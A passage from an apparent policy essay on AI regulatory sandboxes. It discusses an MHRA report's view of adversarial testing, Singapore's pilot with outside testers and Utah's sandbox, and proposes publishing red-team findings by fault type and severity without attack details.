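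The MHRA concluded that manufacturers who rely on adversarial tests may prepare for rare conditions and miss ordinary variation. This is a fair warning against using such tests alone, but a trial among clinicians who have no reason to attack the product cannot show how well it withstands an attack. Rare failures can also do the most damage, which is why the same report advises manufacturers to consider the severity of errors as well as their frequency. The report makes 31 recommendations but does not recommend adversarial testing.

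Other programmes provide no stronger evidence that sandboxes have led to better rules. The published lessons from Singapore's pilot with outside testing firms were about testing methods, and Mindgard's findings about Doctronic concerned a chatbot outside Utah's sandbox. Regulators may have used confidential red-team results when they drafted rules, but outsiders could not check this.

A sandbox could publish such results without teaching anyone how to repeat the attack if it gave only the type of fault, the number of attempts, the harm that could follow and whether the repair worked. If the regulator also had to respond to each serious finding when it next revised its rules, as Utah's agencies must respond to a completed trial, outsiders could see which findings had changed a rule and which the regulator had rejected.
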